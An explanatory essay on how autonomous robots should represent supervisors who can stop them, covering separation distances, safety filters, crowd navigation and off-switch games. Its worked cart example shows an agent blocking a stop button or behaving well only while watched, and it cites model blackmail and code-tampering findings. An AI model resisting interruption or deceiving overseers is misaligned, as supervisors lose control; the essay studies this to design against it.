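# How autonomous agents should represent supervising humans who are physically present

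## The problem, a worked example and the basic terms

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that selects its own actions to pursue a goal someone has given it. Its supervisor is the person entitled to stop, correct or redirect it. When the agent is a robot, that person is often close by. A factory operator works a few metres from the machine, a handler walks behind a legged robot holding its tether (a rope or harness that limits it), and a safety driver sits inside a self-driving car. Anything these supervisors do to change the machine's behaviour is an intervention, such as pressing a stop button, taking the wheel, pushing the robot or pulling on the tether.

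A robot that plans its movements uses a model of its surroundings, which include its supervisor. The model may contain only her position, or it may also predict where she will walk next, but neither records that she has the right to end the task. The problem is to decide what the model should contain about her and how the robot should use that information.

### Body, decision-maker, authority

The supervisor is a body with a position, a speed and a limit to the force she can take without injury. She is also a decision-maker who watches the robot, forms expectations about it and acts on them. Finally, she is an authority, which a passer-by may not be, so the robot has to stop when she orders it to.

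The safety design in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a different device for each aspect. A light curtain, a row of beams across the open side of the robot's work area, responds only to bodies. It triggers a stop whether a supervisor, a stranger or the robot itself crosses it. The emergency-stop button responds to a person's decision to press it. After either kind of stop, the robot stands still and balanced (a humanoid that lost power would fall over) until the operator acknowledges the stop at a control panel. This requirement concerns authority, since the robot cannot authorize itself to continue. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, is looser. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), it permits a robot to resume automatically under defined conditions after a monitored stop in an operator's presence.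 That seems sensible if the operator's body was the only reason for the stop, but much less so if she meant the robot to stay where it was.

Early planners for robots that move among pedestrians assumed that people were moving obstacles with little or no intelligence, an assumption that *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021) calls problematic in practice. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, argued that robots can already deal with obstacles, but people reason about the robot, decide and act, so the robot has to predict what they will think, want and do.

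A robot might predict the behaviour of a supervisor and a visitor equally well, even though only one of them may give it orders. The roboticists Murphy and Woods proposed that a robot must respond to humans "as appropriate for their roles", as *Roboethics principles and policies in Europe and North America* reports. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) uses "interruption authority" for the question of who may stop what, under what conditions and against whose objection. The answer differs from machine to machine. Anyone present may press the red button beside an escalator, but a chemical plant needs trained operators to shut it down in the right order. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop button or something similar on high-risk systems, but Perez points out that such rules rarely specify who may use it.

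A person who is allowed to stop a machine will not always do so. Perez describes a case from February 2026 in which a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past him without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Factories have a milder version of this problem. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) notes that people tend to let a process run because an emergency stop can mean an expensive interruption and an awkward restart. A robot therefore cannot be certain that a person will intervene.

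### A drone that existed only in a talk

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone assigned to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator made the final decision on each strike. He said the drone killed the operator because it earned points for destroying sites and the operator sometimes refused permission. After the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* reproduces the society's account at length.

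None of this happened, in the air or in a simulator. On 2 June the society published a correction in which Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator* (Tuquero, 2023) gives the dates and the wording. An Air Force spokesperson gave the same denial to Full Fact, which could not find out where the thought experiment came from (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, 2023). The story is therefore not evidence of how trained drones behave. Hamilton maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible, and that claim can be checked by argument.

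The drone loses points when the operator says "no". Any act that prevents the "no" from arriving recovers those points, minus any points lost for the act itself. The trainers penalized one such act, killing the operator, but did not change the gain from preventing a "no". Destroying the tower produced the same gain and carried no penalty.

There is a gap in the story, though. If the drone needed a "yes" before it could fire, a dead operator or a ruined tower would have ended its mission. The plot works only if the drone treats silence as permission. The War Zone raised a version of this point, and also asked why the designers would deduct points for such attacks when they could have made them impossible. A machine that runs only while its supervisor keeps saying yes gains nothing by cutting her off. (It may gain something by obtaining the "yes" in ways she would not approve of, which is a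 different difficulty.)

### The delivery cart

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a smaller example. A cart has to carry a box across a warehouse. Its supervisor is on the same floor, and there is a stop button on the wall.

Four terms describe the cart's situation. The *state* is everything about the current moment that affects what happens next. Here it consists of where the cart, the box and the supervisor are, and whether the button works. An *action* is something the cart can do. A *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The *reward* is a number assigned to what happens, and designers build or train the agent to make the total reward as large as possible. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent multiplies each possible reward by its probability and adds the results.

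A completed delivery is worth 10 and a stopped one is worth 0. If the supervisor can reach the button, she presses it with probability 0.4. Taking the free route, which leaves her way to the button clear, therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The cart can also stand between her and the button until the danger of a stop has passed. This makes the delivery certain, but the delay subtracts 1, so blocking her is worth 10 − 1 = 9, which is 3 more than the free route.

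Suppose the designers notice the risk to her and add a penalty of 100 for any collision. The table includes a third policy, running into her, on the assumption that a collision would otherwise carry no penalty and would prevent the stop.

| Policy | Worth without the penalty | Worth with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her way to the button free | 6 | 6 |
| Stand between her and the button | 9 | 9 |
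| Run into her | 10 | −90 |

The penalty works as its designers intended, making the previously most rewarding policy by far the worst. It doesn't affect the choice between the other two, because blocking doesn't involve touching anyone.

With these stakes, the agent benefits from blocking whenever the probability of a stop is above 0.1, because 10 times that probability then exceeds the penalty of 1 for blocking. The agent therefore has reason to obstruct a supervisor who often uses her authority but not one who hardly ever intervenes, which is an undesirable property in a machine.

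Adding a second penalty, for blocking, would make the free route better if the penalty were above 3. But the cart might instead stack boxes in front of the button, or wait until she has walked to the far end of the hall, and each of these needs its own penalty. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, describe explicitly listing all such safety constraints as labour-intensive and brittle. A fixed penalty can also be too small when the task is worth more. If a delivery were worth 1,000, the free route would yield 600 and blocking 999, so the penalty would have to exceed 399. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, conclude more generally that a shutdown order has to count for infinitely more than the task if evading it is to be impermissible whatever the task is worth.

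Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, makes a similar claim about language-model agents. Anthropic's training cut the rate at which its model Claude resorted to blackmail in a staged test from 65 to 19 per cent, and later models came close to zero, but its researchers then found four other kinds of bad behaviour, including secretly tampering with code. Chin concludes that the same motive had appeared in another form. That may be right, but the other three were helping a user commit fraud, doctoring transcripts and encouraging a user to share private information, and it isn't easy to see one motive behind all four. The cart is a clearer example because we can read its motive directly from the numbers.

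The delivery cart example closely resembles a published one. Leike and colleagues built a small simulated warehouse in which the agent's path to its goal crosses a square that interrupts it half the time and holds it there until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a longer path over a button, and an agent that maximises its reward does so. The stated purpose of the interruptions is to prevent collisions with warehouse workers, but the simulation contains no workers, and nobody decides to interrupt. The delivery cart example includes a person, whom the cart could hit or obstruct.

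Even so, the cart's model of her is crude, because the 0.4 represents her decision as a chance event with a fixed probability and no reason behind it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. It shows that if the robot treats the human's decision as pure chance, waiting is never better than the best of the other two options, and is nearly always worse. The free route's 0.6 × 10 is the paper's formula with the cart's numbers in it.

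### Instrumental incentives and side effects

The cart gets no reward for blocking her, but blocking her makes a delivery more likely. An incentive to control something only because doing so helps to obtain reward is called an *instrumental incentive*. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the idea precisely, using a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The agent can have an instrumental incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision to that variable and then to the reward. For the cart, the chain runs from where it stands, to whether she can reach the button, to whether the delivery goes through. The diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but working out its strength requires numbers. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines the same tendency in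 learning agents whose supervisor overrides some of their actions. It finds that certain training methods favour policies that steer towards situations in which the supervisor can override less, for example by hiding from her or disabling the off switch beforehand.

If the chain does not reach the reward, the effect on the supervisor is a side effect. Suppose she also looks after a conveyor belt with its own stop button, and the cart parks in front of that button while it unloads, so she cannot stop the belt. Nothing in the cart's reward depends on the belt, so the cart has no incentive to keep her away from it, and would park in the same place if the button were a light switch. The result is as bad for her as deliberate obstruction, but it is a different engineering fault, and removing an incentive to block her would not fix it.

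*Operator-preserving behaviour* leaves the supervisor unharmed and still able to see, reach and use the means of intervening. A collision violates the first condition. Boxes stacked in front of a button hide it, a cart parked there puts it out of reach, and the loss of the tower in Hamilton's imaginary case left an operator whose orders had no effect. The definition depends on what the supervisor can still do, whatever the agent's reasons, so the cart in front of the conveyor's button fails it too. Benavoli and colleagues use "the shutdown problem" for a different task, designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job competently. An agent could meet all three requirements and still park where it blocks the button. It is disputed whether any incentive played a part in recorded cases such as the humanoid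 that thrashed on its tether or the robot dog that resisted shutdown in some trials.

### Ways to represent her

Safety engineers commonly represent the supervisor as a body that the robot must not strike. Dragan and other human-robot interaction researchers represent her as a person whose responses the robot predicts and plans around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat her actions, including pressing the off switch, as evidence about what the task is for. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, and later Langlois and Everitt, study how to keep her interventions out of what the agent optimises, so that it does not learn to avoid them. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, start from empowerment, a measure in bits of how many distinguishable outcomes someone can bring about by their own actions. On a view of this kind, her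 control is itself something the robot should preserve. Several of these proposals assume that the agent can tell which part of the world is its supervisor. That assumption is not safe for an embedded agent, which is itself part of the world it acts on.

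## The supervisor as a body to avoid or a person to plan around

The simplest way for a robot to represent its supervisor is by her distance from it. Industrial safety engineers have long relied on distance alone, because robot arms can seriously injure the people beside them and sensors can measure distance without any model of what a person intends. Roboticists who wanted machines to move through corridors, homes and traffic found that a robot using only distance often couldn't find a path, so they added estimates of where a person will walk, whether she has noticed the robot and how she will respond to it.

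### The protective separation distance

Robot arms traditionally worked behind fences. Under newer rules a person may enter the workspace of a running robot, provided that it stops before she can reach it. The gap this requires is the *protective separation distance*. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the official definition, which is the shortest distance the rules permit between any person in the shared workspace and any moving part of the robot that could hurt her. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* reproduces the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

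*Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr*

Suppose the delivery cart travels at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to detect the supervisor and start braking, and takes another 0.4 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Delivery cart |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far she walks while the cart reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.80 m |
| Sr | How far the cart travels before its brakes act | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
| Ss | How far the cart travels while braking | 0.5 m/s on average × 0.4 s = 0.20 m |
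| C | How far part of her body can enter the sensor's field before detection | 0.10 m |
| Zd | Error in her measured position | 0.05 m |
| Zr | Error in the cart's own position | 0.05 m |
| Sp | Protective separation distance | 1.30 m |

If the robot does not measure her walking speed, the specification assumes 1.6 m/s. The values of C, Zd and Zr are assumptions for the example. Most of the 1.3 m comes from her movement, so the time the cart takes to stop matters more than the distance it travels while stopping. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) describes an arm whose tip moves at 5 m/s but that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops within a tenth of a second. The arm needs 0.236 m before the allowances for intrusion and for error in the person's position, compared with 1.1 m for the cart without its margins. If worn brakes doubled the cart's braking time, the full distance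 would grow from 1.3 m to 2.14 m.

Humanoid robots stop slowly. The one in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* takes about 1.1 seconds to stop in the worst case, mostly to reach a balanced halt, and a person walks 1.76 m in that time. These figures may be too low, because they appear to use the measured wireless delay of at most 39 milliseconds, although the system tolerates up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost. With the larger value, the person covers about 2 m, and the robot may also be walking towards them.

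*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the calculation has to use worst-case times, including the effects of hardware faults. Yet its framework leaves out the stopping distance Ss, on the grounds that the framework's purpose is to avoid having to stop the robot. That seems hard to justify for cases where slowing down isn't enough.

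In practice a robot usually slows down before it has to stop. The robot cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) have a protective field around the robot, inside a wider warning field. The arm runs at full speed while both fields are empty, slows in proportion to how far a person has crossed the warning field, and stops once she enters the protective field. With boundaries at 1.3 m and 2.3 m, the cart would run at half speed when she was 1.8 m away. The paper then uses cameras to record where people stand over time, represents the operators as a heat map of those positions, and adjusts the fields to fit.

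That poverty of detail is the main attraction. The cart needs no theory of the supervisor's intentions and no opinion on whether she is paying attention, so it cannot get either of them wrong. A visitor gets the same 1.3 m as she does. (The price is that a hand on the cart's side counts only as a violation, even if she is pushing it to show it where to go.)

### The standards behind the distance

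ISO/TS 15066 was a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. ISO (2025) has since moved most of its requirements into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robots installed to do a particular job. Annex L, which covers the separation distance, is normative, so an installer who claims compliance has to follow it. The standard does not cover the movement of robots mounted on mobile platforms or driverless trucks. A real delivery cart would come under ISO 3691-4, so the 1.3 m figure is borrowed from the rules for industrial robots, although the physics is the same.

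Robots that have to balance, whether on legs or on wheels, are not fully covered by any of these documents. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 3691-4 excludes them, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of moving about, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not apply to industry. In mid-2026 ISO listed the new standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under review, with a second part on installation still to come. Novanta, a supplier taking part in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 and was planned to take three years. Until about 2028, humanoids will therefore enter factories without a finished safety standard of their own.

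Researchers have not filled the gap. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, while far fewer dealt with standards.

### Safety filters

A distance requirement restrains a robot only if something enforces it. A *safety filter* is a separate layer of software between the planner, which pursues the task, and the motors. For the cart it would work like this:

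1. The planner proposes an action, such as driving forward at 1 m/s.
2. The filter calculates where the cart would be a moment later if it did so.
3. It checks whether the cart could still brake in time from there, assuming that the supervisor is walking towards it.
4. If it could, the action goes to the motors unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest action that passes the check, or full braking if none does.

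The check in step 3 has to look beyond the next moment. A cart moving at 1 m/s towards someone 10 cm away has not hit them yet, but no available action will prevent the collision. The filter must therefore keep the cart out of every state in which a collision is unavoidable.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes a widely used mathematical form of this idea. Let *h* be the distance to the supervisor minus the required 1.3 m, so that *h* is positive when the cart is far enough away. The filter accepts an action only if *h* shrinks no faster than α*h*, where α is a constant chosen by the designer. With α = 1 per second and a stationary supervisor, the cart may approach at 1 m/s from 2.3 m away, at 0.5 m/s from 1.8 m, and not at all from 1.3 m. The cart slows gradually, as it does in the warning field.

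The condition is harder to satisfy when the supervisor is moving. If she is 1.8 m away and walking towards the cart at 1.6 m/s, the condition allows the gap to shrink at no more than 0.5 m/s, so the cart would have to reverse at 1.1 m/s, possibly into somebody else. The industrial rule is easier to satisfy because the cart only has to be at rest by the time she reaches it.

A filter has an advantage over the earlier collision penalty, which a valuable enough delivery could outweigh. The filter rejects any collision the planner proposes, regardless of the reward.

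The filter depends on accurate sensor data. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* that an error early in a robot's processing alters the inputs to later stages. If the perception system doesn't detect the supervisor, even a correct filter will approve an action that hits her.

### Digit 5

The American company Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid robot that moves goods in warehouses and factories. In *Built for the Real World*, the company admits that safety was "far from a priority" when a small research team was building robots for its own use. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reported in 2025 that Digit had an emergency-stop button and a safety controller but still had to work inside defined zones.

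The company unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 as a robot that can work without such separation. According to the announcement, quoted in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), the robot continuously monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". In the promotional video, a person comes round a corner and the robot sinks to its knees. Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, says the response depends on what kind of human presence the sensors detect.

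The movement that journalists compared to cowering probably lets the robot shut down safely. A standing humanoid needs power to stay upright, but one already on the floor can switch off its motors without falling on anyone. A robot maker interviewed in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* describes much the same sequence for a robot that meets someone in an aisle. The robot first has to recognize that this is a human and "not a stone pillar", and then power off parts of itself.

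Agility uses a separate device for deliberate human control. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a partnership with FORT Robotics that includes a pendant with which a manager can immediately stop a robot, as well as systems that extend the robot's awareness of people beyond its own sensors. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, so there is no evidence yet that it works among busy staff. As described, its sensors respond to anyone nearby, while the manager exercises authority through the pendant.

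### Why a robot freezes in a crowd

A robot that must keep 1.3 m from everyone cannot pass between two people unless the gap between them is at least 2.6 m plus the robot's own width. Such gaps are rare in a busy corridor. Predicting where people will move makes the problem worse at first, because their positions become less certain the further ahead the robot predicts. A few seconds ahead, the areas where people might be can cover the whole corridor, so every route forward looks dangerous and the robot stays where it is.

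Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, used the term "freezing robot problem" for a robot that stops in a dense crowd because its planner judges every path unsafe. They argued that predicting each person more accurately does not address the cause, since even a perfect forecast of where people would walk if the robot were not there may contain no gap for it to use. Pedestrians get through dense crowds because others make room for them, which a planner cannot account for if it treats people as unresponsive obstacles.

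Their planner therefore considers everyone's paths together, including the robot's. It starts with a probability distribution over possible paths for each person and for the robot. It then lowers the probability of any combination in which two of them come too close, so the likely combinations are mostly ones in which everyone gives way a little. The robot follows its own path from a likely combination. On recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, the method chose paths about as good as those of the real pedestrians, or better.

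In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested the approach on a physical robot in 488 runs. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their improved version. This is strong evidence that caution does not guarantee safety, since a robot that misjudges how people will respond can behave unsafely even when it is trying to keep clear of them.

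The gain depends on people moving out of the way. Pearl (2026), in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*, complains about delivery robots in his neighbourhood that make him step aside, and welcomes Digit 5 for doing the opposite. For a supervisor, having to step aside could be more than an annoyance. If the cart has learned that she always gives way in a narrow aisle, its plans may rely on her doing so even when she is heading for the button.

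### Whether she has noticed the robot

A person looking at her phone will not make room for a robot. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) represents this with a *danger awareness coefficient*, β, which is 1 for a person who takes account of the danger from the robot and 0 for one who is unaware of it or unwilling to act on it.

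The robot assumes that a person chooses her next steps to keep a total penalty low. The penalty is the sum of three terms. The first rises with her distance from her goal, the second rises with her effort, and the third, which is multiplied by β, rises as she gets closer to the robot. When β is 0, the third term disappears and she walks as though the robot were not there. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each of β's two possible values, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of whichever value made the observed step more likely.

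One observation can be enough for the robot to infer that the walker is probably taking it into account. The simulated walker has 25 possible actions, and the robot assumes that half of her choices are random. Suppose she would be expected to step left if she is taking the robot into account (β = 1) and straight ahead if she is not (β = 0). A step to the left then has probability 0.52 if β = 1 and 0.02 if β = 0, so seeing one raises the probability that β = 1 from 50 to 96 per cent. The robot then forecasts her position, weighting both possibilities, and chooses an efficient path with at most a 5 per cent chance of collision.

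In the main simulation, the robot and the walker crossed paths at right angles. Both took smoother and shorter paths when the robot's model assumed that the walker also looks ahead. Letting the robot plan further ahead did not make up for omitting that assumption.

But the simulation is a weak test of the coefficient. The walker has β = 1 throughout. With the published weights, the danger term in her cost falls only from 2.5 at contact to about 2.3 at ten metres, while the term for her goal starts at 100. A concerned and an unconcerned walker would take almost the same steps, so the robot would learn little by watching them. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh also tried the scheme on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with an arm.

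Under this model, the robot can mistake a supervisor's attempt to stop it for carelessness. If she walks straight towards the robot to press a stop button mounted on it, she isn't trying to keep her distance, so the robot's belief shifts towards β = 0, meaning that she is unaware or careless. The safe response to a careless pedestrian is to move out of her way, which here would take the button out of her reach.

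### What she is trying to do

It would help if the robot could work out why she was approaching. *HINT-Plan* (Liu, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that infers a person's goal from a series of camera images and then plans for the person and the robot together. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, receives the images, a structured description of the building and its contents, and the robot's instructions. It outputs the person's apparent goal as a state of the world, such as a pie being on the kitchen table.

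A conventional planning program then looks for a sequence of actions for the robot and another for the person that achieve both goals without requiring them to use the same object at once. The person's sequence is only a plausible way for her to continue, since she may have several ways to reach her goal. Liu and colleagues consider the goal easier to predict than the exact steps.

In a photorealistic simulation with six human activities, four scenes and two kinds of robot task, the joint plan succeeded in 69.71 per cent of trials. It succeeded in 99.60 per cent of the trials in which the system had correctly identified and expressed both goals. Nearly all the failures therefore arose in understanding the scene and the goals rather than in planning.

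This representation is more promising for the delivery cart than treating the supervisor as a moving body. If the cart recognized that she wanted to reach the button, a joint plan would have to leave the button within her reach. But she wants to reach it in order to stop the delivery. The planner must satisfy both her goal and the robot's, and it gives hers no priority, so it has no solution. Liu and colleagues assume a cooperative person and treat arbitrary departures from the expected behaviour as out of scope.

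### Planning through her reactions

The robot can also choose its actions for the effect they will have on the supervisor. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave a self-driving car a model of a human driver with her own reward function, estimated from recorded driving. For each short plan it might follow, the car computes the driver's best response and scores the plan and response together using its own reward function. It then carries out the highest-scoring plan.

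A car that ignores how drivers will respond to it waits until there is a large enough gap in traffic. The car in this study could merge in front of a human driver because it predicted that she would brake. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to get the human to go first, although nobody had programmed it to do that. Drivers in a simulator responded in the intended direction.

Drivers influence one another all the time, and traffic depends on it. An autonomous car's influence can also be helpful, as when it makes clear that the other driver may go. But in some experiments, Sadigh and colleagues rewarded the car directly for changing what the human driver did, for instance by making her slow down. A supervisor's intervention is also a human response, so an agent can use the same calculation to find actions that make intervention less likely.

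### Both views on the warehouse floor

A cart parked across an aisle, 2 m from the supervisor, can block her from the stop button behind it while complying with the required separation distance of 1.3 m. It could park even closer, because the required distance applies only to moving parts. The safety rule requires the cart to stand still when in doubt, even if that blocks her way. A humanoid sitting in the same aisle would also block her.

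The filter rules out running into her but, like the collision penalty, leaves blocking worth more than the free route.

The separation distance does let her interrupt the moving cart without reaching a button, because the cart has to stop if she gets within 1.3 m of it. But this gives the cart another reason to keep away from her, and if its designers let it resume automatically, it will set off again as soon as she steps back.

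A designer could add another condition to the filter, such as requiring the cart to always leave a path one metre wide between the supervisor and the button. This would stop the cart from blocking the aisle with its own body, whatever the delivery was worth, and is probably the best the keep-clear approach can do. But the filter would have to know which person is the supervisor and which object is the button, so it would no longer treat her as just a body at a certain distance. It would also need a further condition to stop the cart from blocking the path with boxes.

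Better prediction can make the cart's behaviour worse. In the original example, the cart's only information about the supervisor is that she stops it 40 per cent of the time. Suppose the designers add a penalty of 4 for blocking her, on top of the 1 already deducted for the delay. Blocking is now worth 5 and the free route 6, so the cart leaves her way clear. Then an upgrade lets the cart predict, from her posture and direction, exactly when she will press the button.

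| Policy | Cart cannot predict her | Cart predicts her exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Always leave her way free | 6 | 6 |
| Always block | 5 | 5 |
| Block only when she is about to press | Not available | 8 |

The 8 is the sum of 0.6 × 10, for the times when she would not have intervened, and 0.4 × 5, for the times when the cart gets in her way first. The penalty was large enough to deter a cart that knew only the average. A cart that can tell the cases apart blocks her whenever it thinks she is more likely than not to stop it, and the designers would have to raise the total deduction for blocking to 10 to deter it completely. She would also find the problem hard to notice, because the cart would behave well in the 60 per cent of cases in which she did not want to stop it.

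The fault lies in the cart's objective, and a better-designed cart could use the same prediction to move out of her way early. Still, engineers who add a model of the supervisor to make a robot smoother and more considerate should expect the robot to use that model for whatever its reward favours.

### Interlocks that need no cooperation

Many safety engineers would object that the cart's preferences ought not to matter. A stop button can be wired to disconnect the motors from their power supply regardless of the cart's plans, predictions or rewards, and a wheeled cart without power soon stops. For a comparable emergency stop, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* estimates about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours in the two switches that cut the power. We don't know enough about the inner workings of learned policies to support such an estimate for them.

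This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a supervisor's control must depend on the agent's goodwill. But the wiring only protects the connection from the button to the motors. The cart in the aisle still hinders the supervisor from reaching the button, and the agent gains as much from blocking as before.

She could carry the button with her, as with the pendant for Digit 5. A cart would then gain nothing by standing in her way. If the pendant works by radio, the cart might drive behind steel shelving where the signal does not reach, but engineers can make it stop when it loses the signal. The Siemens engineers who built the humanoid cell did this with their robot. They cut the connection in four different ways, three times each, and every time the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. A cart with such a link would stop when it went out of range and lose the delivery,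 so its reward gives it a reason to stay in contact.

Legged robots weaken the argument. A walking humanoid falls if it loses power, so its stop command goes to the software that keeps it balanced. That software may have to complete a step first, and stopping too abruptly can also cause a fall. The engineers could certify the equipment up to the point where the command left their controller, but not the robot's response. An interlock of this kind therefore needs some cooperation from the machine, although a separate balancing program with no information about the task would have no reason to withhold it.

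The supervisor still has to decide to press the stop button. Suppose that by driving slowly whenever she can see it, the cart loses 0.5 in time but reduces the probability of a stop from 0.4 to 0.1. This is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5, compared with 6 for the free route, and it leaves the button, the pendant and the wiring untouched. She has good reason to intervene less if the cart is just as careful out of her sight, but she has been misled if it speeds up as soon as she turns away. The cart's calculation gives 8.5 in both cases.

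## The supervisor as evidence about what the task is for

A cart that drives slowly only while its supervisor is watching treats her stop purely as a lost delivery. Its designers fixed the value of every delivery at 10, so it counts every stop as a mistake. But people usually have a reason for stopping a machine, such as a leaking box or a cancelled order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed building robots that are unsure how much their task is worth to the people they serve, and that treat an intervention as evidence of its value. If the supervisor stops such a robot, carrying on would probably have been bad for her, so the robot has a reason to leave her able to stop it.

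Researchers call the general setting an *assistance game*. As Benavoli and colleagues describe it, the human and the robot share one utility function, which scores each outcome by how good it is for the human. Only the human knows the function, and the robot has to learn it from her behaviour.

### The off-switch game

The game concerns a single action, such as one delivery, whose value to the human is *U*. The robot doesn't know *U* but assigns a probability to each possible value. Acting without asking has an expected value of E[*U*], while switching itself off is worth 0. The robot can also propose the action and wait.

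Suppose the human knows *U* and is rational, in the sense that she allows the action when *U* is zero or more and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting then yields *U* in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is the larger of *U* and 0, or max(*U*, 0). Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average:

*E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)*

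The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without her, so it never loses by waiting. It strictly gains if it gives any probability to both a good and a bad outcome, however confident it is that the action is good.

Suppose a delivery by the cart is worth 10 to the supervisor with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. She stops all the harmful deliveries and no others, and blocking her still carries a penalty of 1.

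| Policy | Calculation | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her way to the button free | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Never set out | | 0 |
| Stand between her and the button | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) − 1 | −3 |

She presses the button as often as in the original example, and the free route is still worth 6. But the value of blocking falls from 9 to −3, because the additional deliveries it allows are the harmful ones.

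The cart also no longer gains by misleading her. Driving slowly only when she can see it, which was worth 8.5 before, now lets three quarters of the harmful deliveries through and is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) − 0.5 = −0.5. Better prediction also becomes harmless, because a cart that predicts that she will stop it has learned that the delivery is harmful, and does best to stop on its own.

The designers couldn't get the same result by giving the cart a fixed reward of −2, the average value, because it would then never set out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that replacing an uncertain reward with its average is normally harmless in AI, but only because the agent normally can't learn more about the reward, and the off switch lets it do so.

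### A push as a correction

A supervisor who stops a robot signals that something is wrong, and one who pushes it can also show it what to do differently. Most robot arms make no use of that information. The usual method is *impedance control*, in which an arm behaves as though springs tied it to its planned path, so it gives way when someone pushes it and returns to the path when she lets go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) objected that people mostly push a robot because it is doing the task wrong, so the push is information about the objective.

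Their robot scores a path by adding up features, such as the height of a cup above the table, each multiplied by a weight. The person knows the right weights and the robot doesn't. When she pushes, the robot does the following:

1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, as an estimate of the path she wants.
2. It totals each feature along both paths.
3. It changes each weight in proportion to the difference: *new weight = old weight + α × (total on her path − total on the planned path)*, where α sets how fast it learns.
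4. It plans the rest of the movement again with the new weights.

Suppose the delivery cart's planned path scores 0.2 for distance from a shelf, the path implied by a push scores 0.6, and α is 0.5. The weight on that distance rises by 0.2, and the cart stays farther from the shelf for the rest of the trip without another push.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on ten people with technical backgrounds and a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. The arm started each task with a wrong objective, so it tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed it over a laptop. The researchers showed each participant the correct path and asked her to bring the arm to it with as little pushing as possible. Everyone worked with both the learning robot and one under ordinary impedance control.

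With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm did the task better. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other robot. But they found it no easier to anticipate (4.7 against 4.9). One participant said that pushing hard enough would sometimes make the robot "fall into another mode".

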